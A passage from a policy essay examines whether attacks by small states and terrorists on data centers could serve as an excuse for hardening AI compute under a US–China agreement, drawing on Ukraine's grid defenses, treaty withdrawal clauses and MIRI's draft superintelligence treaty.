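The weapons are also cheap and spreading. According to CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, Iran's drones can hit targets hundreds of miles away and are cheap enough for the groups it backs to acquire in large numbers. *Moving Targets*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, warns that violent extremists may copy how the armies in Ukraine use drones. A country far from its enemies cannot rely on distance alone for protection. In June 2025, Ukraine launched drones from trucks near Russian air bases, one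 of them in Siberia.

A government could easily quote what people have already said about the 2026 attacks to argue against an arms control agreement, although those comments were about the Gulf war. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat responsible for the Gulf, told Reuters that hardening critical infrastructure was "vitally necessary", The Straits Times reported. Eight days after the first Iranian strikes, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026), in *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, urged governments to spread data centers out and to stop treating their security as only a cybersecurity matter. A Defense.info commentary describes the American defense effort as "racing to harden and expand" the country's computing capacity.

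Geography makes the argument weaker than it was in 2001, because the attacks of 2026 happened far from the American and Chinese mainlands. The United States could respond to Iran by protecting American-run sites in the Gulf or by building the next ones somewhere safer, and neither would justify burying a data center in Texas. The 2001 argument concerned cities such as Seattle, which could not be moved out of North Korea's range. Among hostile small states, only North Korea has missiles that can reach the American mainland, and firing one at a data center would be reckless, because Washington would probably assume the warhead was nuclear. China could make the argument about missiles more easily, since it borders both North Korea and India.

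The stakes are also lower than those Bush described when he asked Americans to imagine losing a city. In the strikes of 2026, companies mostly lost equipment and time. It would be hard to call that a threat to a country's supreme interests unless its armed forces relied on the sites. The Lowy Institute's *When war reaches cloud, AI becomes target* suggests that they might where governments have tied classified military and intelligence systems closely to commercial ones. The largest cloud companies can usually shift work to another region, but they lose that advantage in such cases.

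In 2001 the ABM Treaty barred the United States from protecting the whole country against an ICBM in flight. The owner of a data center can choose from many kinds of protection, and some of them would barely reduce a rival's ability to disable the site.

### Which protection stops whom

The table compares seven measures across four kinds of attacker. Entries in italics are inferred from how the weapons and defenses work. The others are based on reported results or published assessments.

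| Measure | Terrorist group | Small state with drones | Small state with missiles | Major power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards and fences | Stop intruders | No | No | No |
| Counter-drone defenses | *Stop a few drones* | Stop some | *No* | *No* |
| Reinforced walls | *Mostly* | Mostly | Stop debris and some hits | *No* |
| Missile defenses | *Poorly suited* | Yes, at high cost | Stop some | No |
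| Burial | *Yes, except for outside power lines* | *Yes, with the same exception* | *Probably* | Only in part |
| Dispersal | *Limits the loss* | Limits the loss | *Limits the loss* | *Adds targets* |
| Concealment | *Helps a little* | Helps little | *Helps little* | No |

Data centers already have guards and fences. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) describes the sites as protected against intruders but not against drones or missiles. A fence far enough from the building may be enough to protect it from a car bomb, the kind of attack Seth Pendley hoped to carry out.

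**Counter-drone defenses.** A defender can jam a drone's signals, catch it in a net, shoot it down or ram it with another drone. In the United States, the main difficulty for private owners is legal. Bernard's *Private Industry Needs Anti-Drone Defenses Too* argues that the government cannot put military air defenses at every refinery and power plant, so operators need the authority to use basic defenses themselves.

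The SAFER SKIES Act gives state and local police that authority at critical infrastructure once they complete federal training. But the FBI runs the only school, in Alabama, and by July 2026 it had trained personnel from just 46 agencies, according to Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, a US Chamber of Commerce submission. That November, after a surge in unauthorized flights over sensitive American sites, federal agencies signed another memorandum on countering drones, according to Vincent (2026), *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*.

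An American government could cite those flights as evidence of a threat. But it could not fairly blame the lack of protection on an agreement with China, because the causes were its own laws and a shortage of training places.

**Reinforced walls.** The best evidence on walls comes from Ukraine's power grid, whose large transformers are as immobile and exposed as a data center's cooling equipment. Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, then head of the grid operator Ukrenergo, described three planned levels of protection in Ukrainian News' *Ukrenergo names 3 levels of protection of energy facilities from air strikes*. The first uses sandbags and wire cages filled with rock or sand to protect against blast and debris from a near miss. The second is a concrete structure meant to survive a direct hit by a Shahed, the Iranian-designed drone that Russia uses. The third was meant to withstand a direct missile strike.

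The first two levels seem to work. Debris damage to substations fell by nearly 60% after workers put up the simple barriers, according to NV's *How Ukraine fortifies its energy facilities from Russian missile and drone strikes*. Energy Minister Denys Shmyhal told parliament that some of the concrete structures had survived as many as 20 drone hits, and that the structures had also withstood missile strikes (Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities*). He added that each one cost less than a Patriot interceptor, about $3 million. Shmyhal was defending his government's program, but Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs an energy research center in Kyiv, also said the structures worked and mentioned a site that four drones had hit without causing damage.

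There are conflicting accounts of the third level of protection. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine completes first phase of power grid armor* (2025) reports that work on it had begun at 22 sites by January 2025. In September 2025, Kharchenko said he had never heard of a site with all three levels, and that the project had closed quickly because the shelters cost three times as much as the equipment inside them (Media Center Ukraine's *Ukraine’s critical infrastructure lacks three-tier protection* (2025)). Both accounts could be right if Ukraine began the work and then abandoned it.

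That cost comparison may not carry over to AI. A large transformer costs a few million dollars, while a hall drawing 20 megawatts would cost about $600 million at Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt. A missile-proof shelter that makes no sense for a transformer might therefore make sense for the hall, even if the shelter cost ten times as much. But an AI company would have trouble enclosing the hall, because nearly all the electricity it uses turns into heat that has to get out. Ukraine also does not try to cover whole substations, which occupy 20 to 70 hectares, and the original plan for the Emirati campus covered 2,600 hectares.

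Hardening also has to protect against the indirect effects of a strike. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that the strikes on the Amazon sites cut power and set off fire suppression systems, whose water did further damage.

Ukraine needs Patriot batteries against ballistic missiles and shorter-range systems against drones, according to RUSI's *Fighting for the Light*. Either type can run short. CNAS found that repeated drone attacks after October 2023 depleted American interceptor stocks in the Middle East. Shmyhal preferred concrete partly because an interceptor may miss.

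Missile defenses would be more practical for data centers than for every refinery, since a few dozen sites hold most of the AI compute. An interceptor battery at each site could stop a few missiles from a small state, but a major power could fire more missiles than the battery had interceptors, or use hypersonic ones, which the battery would probably miss. A rival major power would still have reason to watch how many interceptors each site received.

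An AI power could harden its compute by burying it. Rich Miller's *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (2026) explains that data bunkers are a small specialty within the industry, built to survive natural disasters or even nuclear strikes, but that they are expensive. Rock overhead should defeat most weapons that a terrorist group or small state could use, although power lines and cooling equipment would still have to reach the surface. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a major power could still hack the site, recruit an insider, sabotage the construction or threaten something else that the owner valued.

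Dispersing computing work over many sites limits how much any one attack can destroy. Ukraine is doing this with electricity by replacing large power plants with hundreds of small generators. Dispersal could hinder a rival more than walls would, even though it looks harmless because it involves no fortification. A major power can break a wall with a bigger weapon, but hitting 50 sites instead of five would take a much larger attack, with a greater risk of war.

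**Concealment.** According to the Lowy Institute, data centers are easy to find even when their owners do not disclose them, because satellites can see the cooling units and generators and because the sites need good supplies of power and water. Iran's map of Stargate UAE supports this. Antoniuk reports that Russia has tried smoke screens. These hide a building from an approaching drone, but not from someone who already has its coordinates. Concealment would do little against small states and would make it harder for a rival to check what a government was doing. The third-party argument therefore supports it less than the other ways of hardening compute.

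An AI power could get most of the protection it needed against terrorists and small states with drones from fences, counter-drone defenses and concrete around vulnerable equipment. The International Energy Agency found that Ukraine had repelled some recent attacks by combining light barriers and concrete with air defense. A rival with heavy missiles could still disable a site protected this way. The argument for burying the site depends on the threat from small states with missiles, against which concrete is less reliable.

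### What a rival can infer from burial

Suppose an AI power starts burying its largest data centers and says it fears a small state. Its rival has to judge whether this is the real reason or whether the AI power is preparing a breakout. An example with invented numbers shows how much that judgment depends on the threat.

Imagine 100 governments in this position. The rival thinks that 20 of them seek breakout and 80 sincerely want only to protect themselves. At first small states have no missiles that can reach the sites. Of the breakout-seekers, 60% bury their data centers anyway, to escape the rival. Only 10% of the sincere governments do so, since burial is slow and expensive and they have little need of it. That makes 12 breakout-seekers and 8 sincere governments with buried sites:

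12 ÷ (12 + 8) = 60%

Burial has tripled the rival's suspicion, from 20% to 60%. Now suppose that small states acquire missiles that can reach the sites, and half of the sincere governments respond by burying them. The breakout-seekers behave as before:

12 ÷ (12 + 40) ≈ 23%

| | Small states without missiles | Small states with missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout-seekers that bury, out of 20 | 12 | 12 |
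| Sincere governments that bury, out of 80 | 8 | 40 |
| Chance that a government that buries seeks breakout | 60% | 23% |
| Chance that a government that does not bury seeks breakout | 10% | 17% |

The missile threat gives a sincere government a good reason to bury its data centers, so burial now reveals very little about its intentions and raises the rival's suspicion only from 20% to 23%. Leaving the sites exposed on the surface also reassures the rival less than before. It used to lower suspicion from 20% to 10%, but now lowers it only to 17%.

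The rival's estimate changes somewhat if the breakout-seekers also fear the missiles. If 90% of them bury their sites instead of 60%, the estimate is 31%, still far below 60%. The estimate is more sensitive to how sincere governments behave. If the share of them that bury their sites rises only from 10% to 15%, the estimate drops from 60% to 50%. A government planning a breakout therefore has a strong incentive to exaggerate the danger from small states, or to wait for a real attack and start digging afterwards.

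The protection also has to fit the threat. If small states have only drones, most governments that sincerely fear them will build concrete walls, so burying compute remains nearly as suspicious as before. The strikes by Iran and Ukraine in 2026 would therefore give a government a good excuse for walls but a poor one for a bunker. To judge the excuse, the rival would have to know which weapons the small states had, and American analysts disagreed about that for most of the 1990s.

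It could also look at what the government buries. Suppose 80% of the breakout-seekers with buried sites put their main AI training site underground, while only 20% of the sincere ones do, because the rest bury military records or backups. If the rival sees a buried training site, its estimate goes back up:

(12 × 0.8) ÷ (12 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.2) ≈ 55%

By this test, the reported Emirati idea of storing the most sensitive data inside mountains looks fairly innocent, but a bunker for the newest AI chips would not look innocent if it were far from any small state's missiles.

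### Why a sincere explanation may not be enough

A rival may not care much about intentions. In the example, the arrival of missiles raises the number of governments with buried sites from 20 to 52, and the rival would have trouble disabling any of those sites. Twelve of the governments seek breakout, as before. The other 40 are sincere today, but a later government could use the same bunkers for a project the rival would want to stop. Russian officials reasoned this way about American radars in 2000, and Trump's 2025 order for Golden Dome gave their reasoning some support. A military planner would probably count all 52 governments, even if diplomats believed most of their explanations.

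The example also assumes that governments decide what to protect, but companies own most American data centers and have their own reasons to harden them. Data centers received more than $178 billion in credit deals in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), and lenders will want to protect what they have financed. The Council on Foreign Relations expects cloud customers to ask for assurances and reports that insurance in the Gulf has become more expensive. American operators have been slower than Russian ones to prepare for drones. Most have no program to do so, according to Ernst's *Drone Threat to Data Centers*, though Ernst writes for a drone industry publication and may be inclined to stress the danger.

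A rival that saw concrete going up around private data centers could not infer much about the government's plans. This would be a limited problem, because a company will normally buy the cheapest protection that satisfies its insurer, and that is unlikely to stop a major power. Few companies would accept the cost and delay of a deep underground site without government help, so a rival that saw a company building one would have good reason to check whether a government was paying for it.

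The rival might also attack before the AI power had finished its bunker. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a modeling study of attacks on compute, gives a rough idea of how much delay this would gain. The model forecasts how many chips each country will have and how quickly its software will improve, removes some of the chips, and calculates how much later the country reaches superintelligence. Destroying even 90% of existing compute made little difference, because more chips are made each year than the year before. Attacking the chip factories as well kept the strikes effective for longer. But in no scenario did an attack in the final year before superintelligence delay it by more than three years.

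The study found that attacks accomplish the most early on, when there are fewer targets and the country still depends on chips that haven't been made yet. It did not model burial, but burial would presumably give a rival more reason to attack early, before some targets moved out of reach. Even one protected site could matter a great deal, because in the model, a country that gave nine-tenths of its surviving compute to its leading AI company nearly canceled the effect of a combined attack on its data centers and chip factories.

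The rival would have strong reasons to hold back, however. It would be attacking a nuclear power over an unfinished building, when it had the least evidence of that country's plans. The study estimates that the rival would have to hit several dozen targets to gain a few years, and describes a preemptive Chinese attack on the United States as almost infeasible. Bombing the excavation alone would be easier, but it would destroy no chips and might convince the owner that it needed a deeper bunker.

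Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow is the nearest real case, though it concerns nuclear material and Iran feared the same countries that objected to the plant. Iran built it inside a mountain. After the United States, Britain and France exposed the plant in 2009, Iran said it needed a backup in case of military attack. The three governments treated the plant's secrecy and size as evidence of a weapons program, but they did not bomb it during construction. The United States attacked it in June 2025, more than 13 years after enrichment began there, with 30,000-pound bombs designed for buried targets.

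## Can an agreement be written to survive third-party threats?

Governments have also cited threats from non-members when leaving the INF Treaty and the ban on landmines, and the wording of those treaties did little to stop them. Better drafting could still help an agreement on exposed compute, mainly by letting a party protect itself against non-members without leaving.

### Exits that blamed an outsider

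When Putin complained in 2007 that the INF Treaty barred Russia from missiles other countries were free to build, the United States partly agreed. That October the two governments used the UN General Assembly to invite every other country to give up such missiles too. None did; the invitation offered them nothing in return, and China, Iran and Pakistan relied on these missiles more than the two superpowers did.

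American officials became more worried as China built more missiles. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95% of China's missile force would violate the INF Treaty if China were a party. Trump mentioned China when he announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, but the formal case in February 2019 rested on Russia's banned cruise missile. Withdrawal is easier to defend in law and to allies when it responds to a violation, so the formal case does not show which reason mattered more. In April 2024 the US Army took a missile launcher to the Philippines that the treaty would have banned, which suggests that the concern about China was real.

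Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the 1997 landmine ban. They cited the threat from Russia, which has laid mines across much of Ukraine. Their case was stronger than the American one in 2001, because Russia had already invaded a neighbor and mines are directly useful against an invading army. Their leaving also didn't release Russia from any limits, because Russia had never joined the ban. The United States gave up a limit on Russian defenses when it left the ABM Treaty, and an AI power that left an agreement on exposed compute would likewise free its rival to harden its own compute.

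Unlike the United States in 2001, North Korea blamed a fellow treaty member when it moved to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It gave notice in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, and complained of American military exercises. As the member blamed, the United States could respond. That June its negotiators offered assurances against the threat or use of force, and North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice, again blaming the United States, and claimed it had only one day left to wait. The talks had kept North Korea in the treaty for almost ten years, though it cheated for part of that time. Russia could not offer similar assurances in 2001 because it could not make promises on behalf of North Korea or al-Qaeda.

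### What the exit clauses require

Helfer (2005) points out in *Exiting Treaties* that most treaties let a member leave without giving a reason. Arms control treaties usually require reasons, but they let the departing state judge whether its reasons are good enough. The table compares the ABM Treaty with five other agreements.

| Agreement | Grounds | Notice | Who receives it | Exit during a war |
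|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Extraordinary events, as the leaver judges them | 6 months | The other party | Allowed |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | The same | 6 months | The other party | Allowed |
| NPT, 1968 | The same | 3 months | All parties and the UN Security Council | Allowed |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | The same | 90 days | All parties, the treaty's own council and the Security Council | Allowed |
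| Landmine ban, 1997 | Any, with a full explanation | 6 months | All parties and the Security Council | Takes effect only after the war |
| Geneva Conventions, 1949 | None required | 1 year | The Swiss government, which tells the others | Takes effect only after peace and the return of prisoners |

Sending the notice to the Security Council gives other governments a chance to act, but the Council did not impose sanctions on North Korea until the country tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The Council would be even less useful against an AI power, because the United States and China can each veto its decisions.

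The bar on leaving during a war suits the Geneva Conventions and the landmine ban because their rules matter most in wartime. But it also means that a government that fears war has to leave before the fighting starts, as the five European states did. Ukraine, which had joined the landmine ban in 2005, was already at war and could not leave lawfully. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, and several members objected that the treaty did not allow this.

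If an agreement on compute barred withdrawal during wartime, a party could not leave while outsiders were attacking data centers, which is also when a government seeking a breakout would have its best excuse to leave. But the bar would encourage a worried government to withdraw at the first sign of trouble. It could also apply for years, because a great power can be in some minor conflict that long.

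Exits from treaties are uncommon but not extremely rare. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties that states concluded in that period, only 191, or 3.5%, had ever lost a member this way. The share was 14% among treaties from the first five years after the war, so the chance that a treaty has lost a member grows as it ages. These figures are a poor guide to an agreement between Washington and Beijing, because Helfer left out treaties with only two parties, which end when either party leaves.

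In *(Re)discovering the continent*, the political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2016) uses a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations to argue that governments fit a treaty's procedures to the difficulty they face. They usually leave themselves a way to renegotiate, deviate or withdraw if they fear that the future may turn out badly, and tend to set up outside monitoring or a way to settle disputes if they fear cheating.

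An agreement on exposed compute would face both difficulties, since nobody knows what weapons small states will have in ten years, and each party would suspect the other of planning a breakout. A right to withdraw protects a government against unknown weapons, but it also lets a cheating party leave lawfully.

Koremenos also found that the average agreement has a withdrawal clause but no escape clause, which would let a member temporarily suspend an obligation while staying in the treaty. The ABM Treaty fits this pattern, so unless Russia agreed to an amendment, the United States had to choose between forgoing a nationwide defense and leaving the treaty.

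### A draft that makes the leaver give up its chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a complete agreement that includes a withdrawal article. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of AI training runs and restrict research. Every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared and monitored site. The draft limits AI development rather than the hardening of data centers, but any agreement on exposed compute would also have to deal with members leaving.

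The draft's grounds for withdrawal repeat the ABM formula almost word for word, and the notice period is 12 months. Unlike the ABM Treaty, the draft does not require a departing state to say which extraordinary events led it to withdraw.

The draft is far stricter about what happens next. During the 12 months, the departing state must either move its larger chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment to a place abroad that the agreement's governing council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, other states may still take "Protective Actions" against it, which can include sabotage and military strikes, if there is credible evidence that it is working toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements for the 12-month period go beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. As a precedent for action against a state that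 has already left, they cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006.

If this rule were applied to exposed compute, third-party threats would be useless as an excuse for breakout, because a government that left to protect its data centers from terrorists would have to give up the chips inside them. But a government that sincerely feared terrorists would lose its chips too, so nobody could sensibly use the right to withdraw. A government determined to keep its chips would ignore the rule, and the other party would then have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT.

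The governing council creates a further difficulty. It would start with two members, the United States and China, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that supervises the removal of chips. A member that had given notice of withdrawal would presumably keep its veto until the 12-month notice period ended. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the text, avoids this with a 15-member council that decides most questions by majority. That is fairer in principle, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let 13 other governments outvote it on the security of its own data centers.

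The draft would also bar countries that stay outside from owning large numbers of AI chips, and would offer them access to supervised computing if they joined. In a post defending the proposal, MIRI lists many ways non-members could undermine it, such as sheltering researchers or undercutting companies that obey the rules. All of them concern outsiders who might build dangerous AI or help someone else do so. Denying AI chips to an outsider that only wanted to destroy a data center would not prevent an attack, because it could use drones instead.

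The draft could even strengthen the third-party argument, because it would have each country gather its chips into a limited number of sites. This is partly so that other parties can more easily watch the sites and, if necessary, disable them, but the sites would also be easier targets for anyone outside the agreement.

### Protection without leaving

**Permitted defenses.** The ABM Treaty's most obvious failing was that it banned nationwide defenses against even a small attacker's missiles. An agreement on compute could instead list the defenses each party may build. Fences, jammers, nets and moderate concrete walls would suit such a list because they stop terrorists and many drones but not a major power's heavy missiles.

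The list would need a measurable limit, much as the 1997 agreements used target speeds to separate regional defenses from strategic ones. The limit could be the size of the warhead that a wall can withstand. A Shahed drone typically carries about 50 kg, and an American Tomahawk cruise missile about 450 kg. The parties could allow walls that stop a Shahed but ban those that stop a Tomahawk. But some small states' missiles carry warheads as heavy as a Tomahawk's, so a government facing them would also want interceptors.

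Interceptors are harder to limit because they can move. Suppose the agreement allowed 40 of them at each of 30 sites. If a site fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage ten missiles, which might be enough against a small state and far too few against a major power. But if the owner gathered all the interceptors around its main training site, it could engage 300:

30 × 40 ÷ 4 = 300

The ABM Treaty dealt with this by banning mobile launchers. A similar ban would be awkward here because modern air-defense batteries generally travel on trucks. The parties would probably need a low national total instead.

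A list of permitted defenses would also make forbidden ones more revealing. In the earlier invented example, 12 governments seeking breakout and 40 sincere ones buried their data centers after small states acquired missiles, so the chance that any one of them sought breakout was only 23%. Suppose that permitted defenses would have satisfied 30 of the 40 sincere governments. The rival's estimate would then be much higher:

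12 ÷ (12 + 10) ≈ 55%

A country could abuse the list by using each new drone or missile abroad to justify another entry. Rumsfeld's complaint about cutting off a dog's tail an inch at a time would then apply to the rival, which would have to keep agreeing. The rival might also refuse the list from the start, because walls and jammers would take away its cheaper and quieter options, such as small drones, and leave it with heavy missiles, whose use would look much more like starting a war.

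**Notice and inspection.** The parties to the ABM Treaty relied on satellites, which could show how many radars and launchers the other side had but not what it meant to do with them. Under a compute agreement, each party could announce new protection before building it and let the other inspect the work. Inspectors could measure walls and count interceptors. They could also check an underground hall's power and cooling to see whether it could run a large number of AI chips, which need far more of both than a vault for backups does.

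Rivals accepted this kind of intrusion under START I. According to Scher and colleagues, the two sides exchanged site diagrams and carried out hundreds of inspections in the treaty's first few years. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires a country to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the governing council agrees unanimously. With only the United States and China on the council, either could block an inspection of itself. An agreement on exposed compute should not let the inspected party veto an inspection.

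Inspectors could use their visits to steal AI secrets or find weak points that saboteurs could exploit. A government that had agreed to leave its data centers exposed to a rival would have little reason to hide their locations from that rival, but it could reasonably fear that the details would reach others. It would be most likely to refuse inspections at sites that handle military or intelligence work, which it would most want to protect.

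An agreement could include a joint review process with a way to break deadlocks. The ABM Treaty had a commission for discussing changes in the strategic situation, but it had no way to break the deadlock when Putin refused to amend the treaty in 2000.

Under an escape clause, a party could name the outside threat and the sites at risk, and the two governments would have, say, 90 days to agree on a response. If they failed, the party could add a specified level of protection at those sites for one year. MIRI's draft contains a similar provision for tightening its rules. When delay would be dangerous, the head of the technical body can change certain limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

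A temporary permission works only for protection that can be removed. A state can remove interceptors and jammers when the year is up, but it is unlikely to dig up a finished bunker. The clause should therefore never allow burial without the rival's consent.

The review would also need an agreed standard of evidence. American forecasts in the 1990s changed sharply depending on the standard used, so the parties should decide in advance whether a threat begins when an outsider could build a weapon, when it tests one or when it deploys one. A standard based on what an outsider "could" do would be easy to abuse, because there is always some country that could build a weapon, but waiting for deployment might leave too little time to respond.

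Both governments would have reasons to avoid such a review. They would have to share intelligence that might reveal their sources, and China might have to agree formally that its ally North Korea was a danger to American data centers. In 2002 Bush and Putin could not even open their joint center for early-warning data.

**Shared defense and guarantees.** The ABM Treaty did not require either party to help the other against outsiders. Two AI powers could promise to punish anyone who attacked the other's data centers, or to lend each other computing capacity after an attack. The second promise would be especially useful, since companies affected by the 2026 strikes lost mainly equipment and time.

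A party could use a guarantee as a pretext for attacking a small state. It could also encourage an outsider to strike the other party's sites while publicly condemning the strike. Neither government is likely to trust the other with its defense, and it is hard to imagine Chinese officers helping to run a shared defense in Texas. Both governments are also friendly with some of the states that the guarantee would be aimed at.

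Scher and colleagues include a more promising idea among their options for discouraging withdrawal. The United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters that let either government shut the other's down permanently. Scher and colleagues suggest this as a penalty for leaving, but it would also keep each country's clusters vulnerable to the other without leaving them vulnerable to third parties, which a thin-walled building cannot do. If China could switch off an American data center, the United States could bury it to protect it from Iranian missiles, and China could still disable it.

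The switches would have to work, however, and Scher and colleagues say today's technology for monitoring chips remotely probably has flaws an owner could exploit. An owner might disable a switch, or a hacker might trigger it. A switch might also be too easy to use. Pressing a button carries less risk than bombing a building, so a government might press it in a crisis on weak evidence. Many officials would refuse to give a rival that power over their economy, even if they were willing to leave the same buildings open to attack.

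Another of their options is to put important AI sites in third countries, which could seize them if a party left. The Iranian strikes in the Gulf are a strong argument against it.

### Slower, clearer and costlier exits

The ABM Treaty's six-month notice period gave Russia little chance to change the American decision, and the United States broke ground for its Alaskan silos on June 15, 2002, two days after the withdrawal took effect. An agreement on compute might require two years' notice and ban preparatory work, such as excavation, during that time.

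The right length for a notice period depends on the fastest protective measure that would worry a rival. If deep burial is as slow as Hendrycks and colleagues estimate, a rival that could see the digging would have years of warning even without a notice period. Dispersing chips to hidden sites could be much quicker, so a long notice period would do more to slow dispersal and concealment than to slow burial.

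Some evidence suggests that long notice periods do not deter governments from signing. Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences*, studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, though few agreements had them. A likely reason is that a long period also binds the other members. They report that Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found longer notice periods in agreements whose members had more incentive to cheat. These findings may not apply to arms control, because a government can wait two years to leave a fisheries agreement without risking the country's survival.

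A long notice period could also be dangerous. The rival would know the date after which it may no longer be able to disable the other side's AI projects, which would give it a reason to attack before then. The withdrawing state could abuse the period by doing everything short of construction, such as ordering steel and training crews. A government whose data centers were already under attack would refuse to wait unless it could use temporary defenses.

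The 2001 US withdrawal notice named no country, missile or date. A stricter withdrawal clause would require the withdrawing state to identify the third party, the weapon and the sites at risk, and to explain why the defenses the treaty permits are not enough.

The agreement should also require a state that withdraws to say what would have to change for it to rejoin. MIRI's draft has a similar rule for states that take military action under the agreement, which must publicly name their targets and the conditions under which they will stop. A rule like this for withdrawal would have required the United States to tell Russia what had to change in Iran before Washington would give up its missile defense sites in Europe.

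Requiring evidence would not guarantee honesty. In February 2003 Colin Powell gave the Security Council a detailed account of Iraqi weapons that turned out not to exist. Because the account was detailed, others could later prove it wrong, which nobody could do with the 2001 note. A government might refuse the requirement because the evidence would expose its spies, or because explaining how a data center could be destroyed would help attackers. It could show such details to the other party in private, but the public would then have to take both governments' word for them.

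No outside panel is likely to have the power to reject the evidence. The landmine ban requires a "full explanation" of any withdrawal, and five European governments easily provided one.

**Obligations that lapse together.** Bush could leave the ABM Treaty and keep nearly everything else he valued, since Russia did not respond by leaving any agreement that was in force. The parties to an agreement on compute could link their obligations in the text. If one party hardened its sites beyond the limits, the other would automatically be free of some of its obligations, such as selling AI chips or admitting inspectors.

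An automatic link is more credible than a threat because nobody has to decide to carry it out. For the same reason, it could turn a limited dispute into a general collapse. A party that wanted to stop inspections might use a slightly too thick wall as an excuse. Governments would also be reluctant to tie a valuable agreement to a fragile one. They should keep hotlines and incident warnings out of any link, since these matter most after other agreements have failed.

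Even without a special clause, concern for its reputation may give a state some reason to stay in an agreement. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, argues that the remaining members of a treaty ratify fewer agreements with a state that has left it. Leaving a treaty with many members therefore does a state more harm. If the United States or China left an agreement between only the two of them, it would let down just one government, whose opinion of it might already be low.

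### Would a government sign, and would it stay?

The main objection to all these stricter terms is that they may deter governments from joining. Helfer argues that when a treaty is too hard to leave, governments may never join, or may break the rules if complying becomes unexpectedly burdensome. But he also argues that if leaving is too easy, members will leave whenever the treaty becomes inconvenient, and the others will not put much effort into complying with it.

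The country that expects to grow stronger has the most reason to hesitate before joining an agreement. Meyer (2010), in *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, argues that such a state will often demand either a larger share of the benefits or an easier exit first. The United States and China may both expect to pull ahead in AI, in which case both would want an easy exit.

Barring withdrawal also does not hold a state that badly wants to leave. Helfer notes that Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization, though neither organization's founding treaty had a withdrawal clause. Those states returned within a few years, and the organizations pretended that they had only been inactive. Ukraine's suspension of the landmine ban is a harder case, because Ukraine was fighting for survival and the treaty explicitly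 barred its exit. An AI power that believed its data centers were in similar danger would probably act the same way.

Secret cheating would be worse for the rival than an open exit, because a state that gives notice tells others what it is doing and when. If giving notice means losing all its larger chip clusters, as in MIRI's draft, a frightened government has a strong reason to cheat in secret instead.

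This favors putting most of the effort into permitted defenses, inspection and temporary exceptions, and keeping exit itself only moderately hard. A government that really feared drones could then get what it needed within the agreement. A government that rejected those options and left anyway would have to explain why, and its rival could draw conclusions about its motives. These measures would not help if the outside threat grew until only deep burial could stop it. A sincere government and one seeking breakout would then want the same bunker, and without something like a reliable off switch, no wording could let the first protect itself without also letting the second break out.

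A fixed term might make stricter exit rules easier to accept. Koremenos found that the typical agreement has an end date, which the ABM Treaty did not, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect their standoff to last for decades. A government that would never permanently give up most of its right to withdraw might do so for three years, because it can forecast small states' weapons that far ahead with some confidence. But a rival planning a breakout could also accept the three-year term, design its bunkers in the meantime and start digging when the agreement expired.
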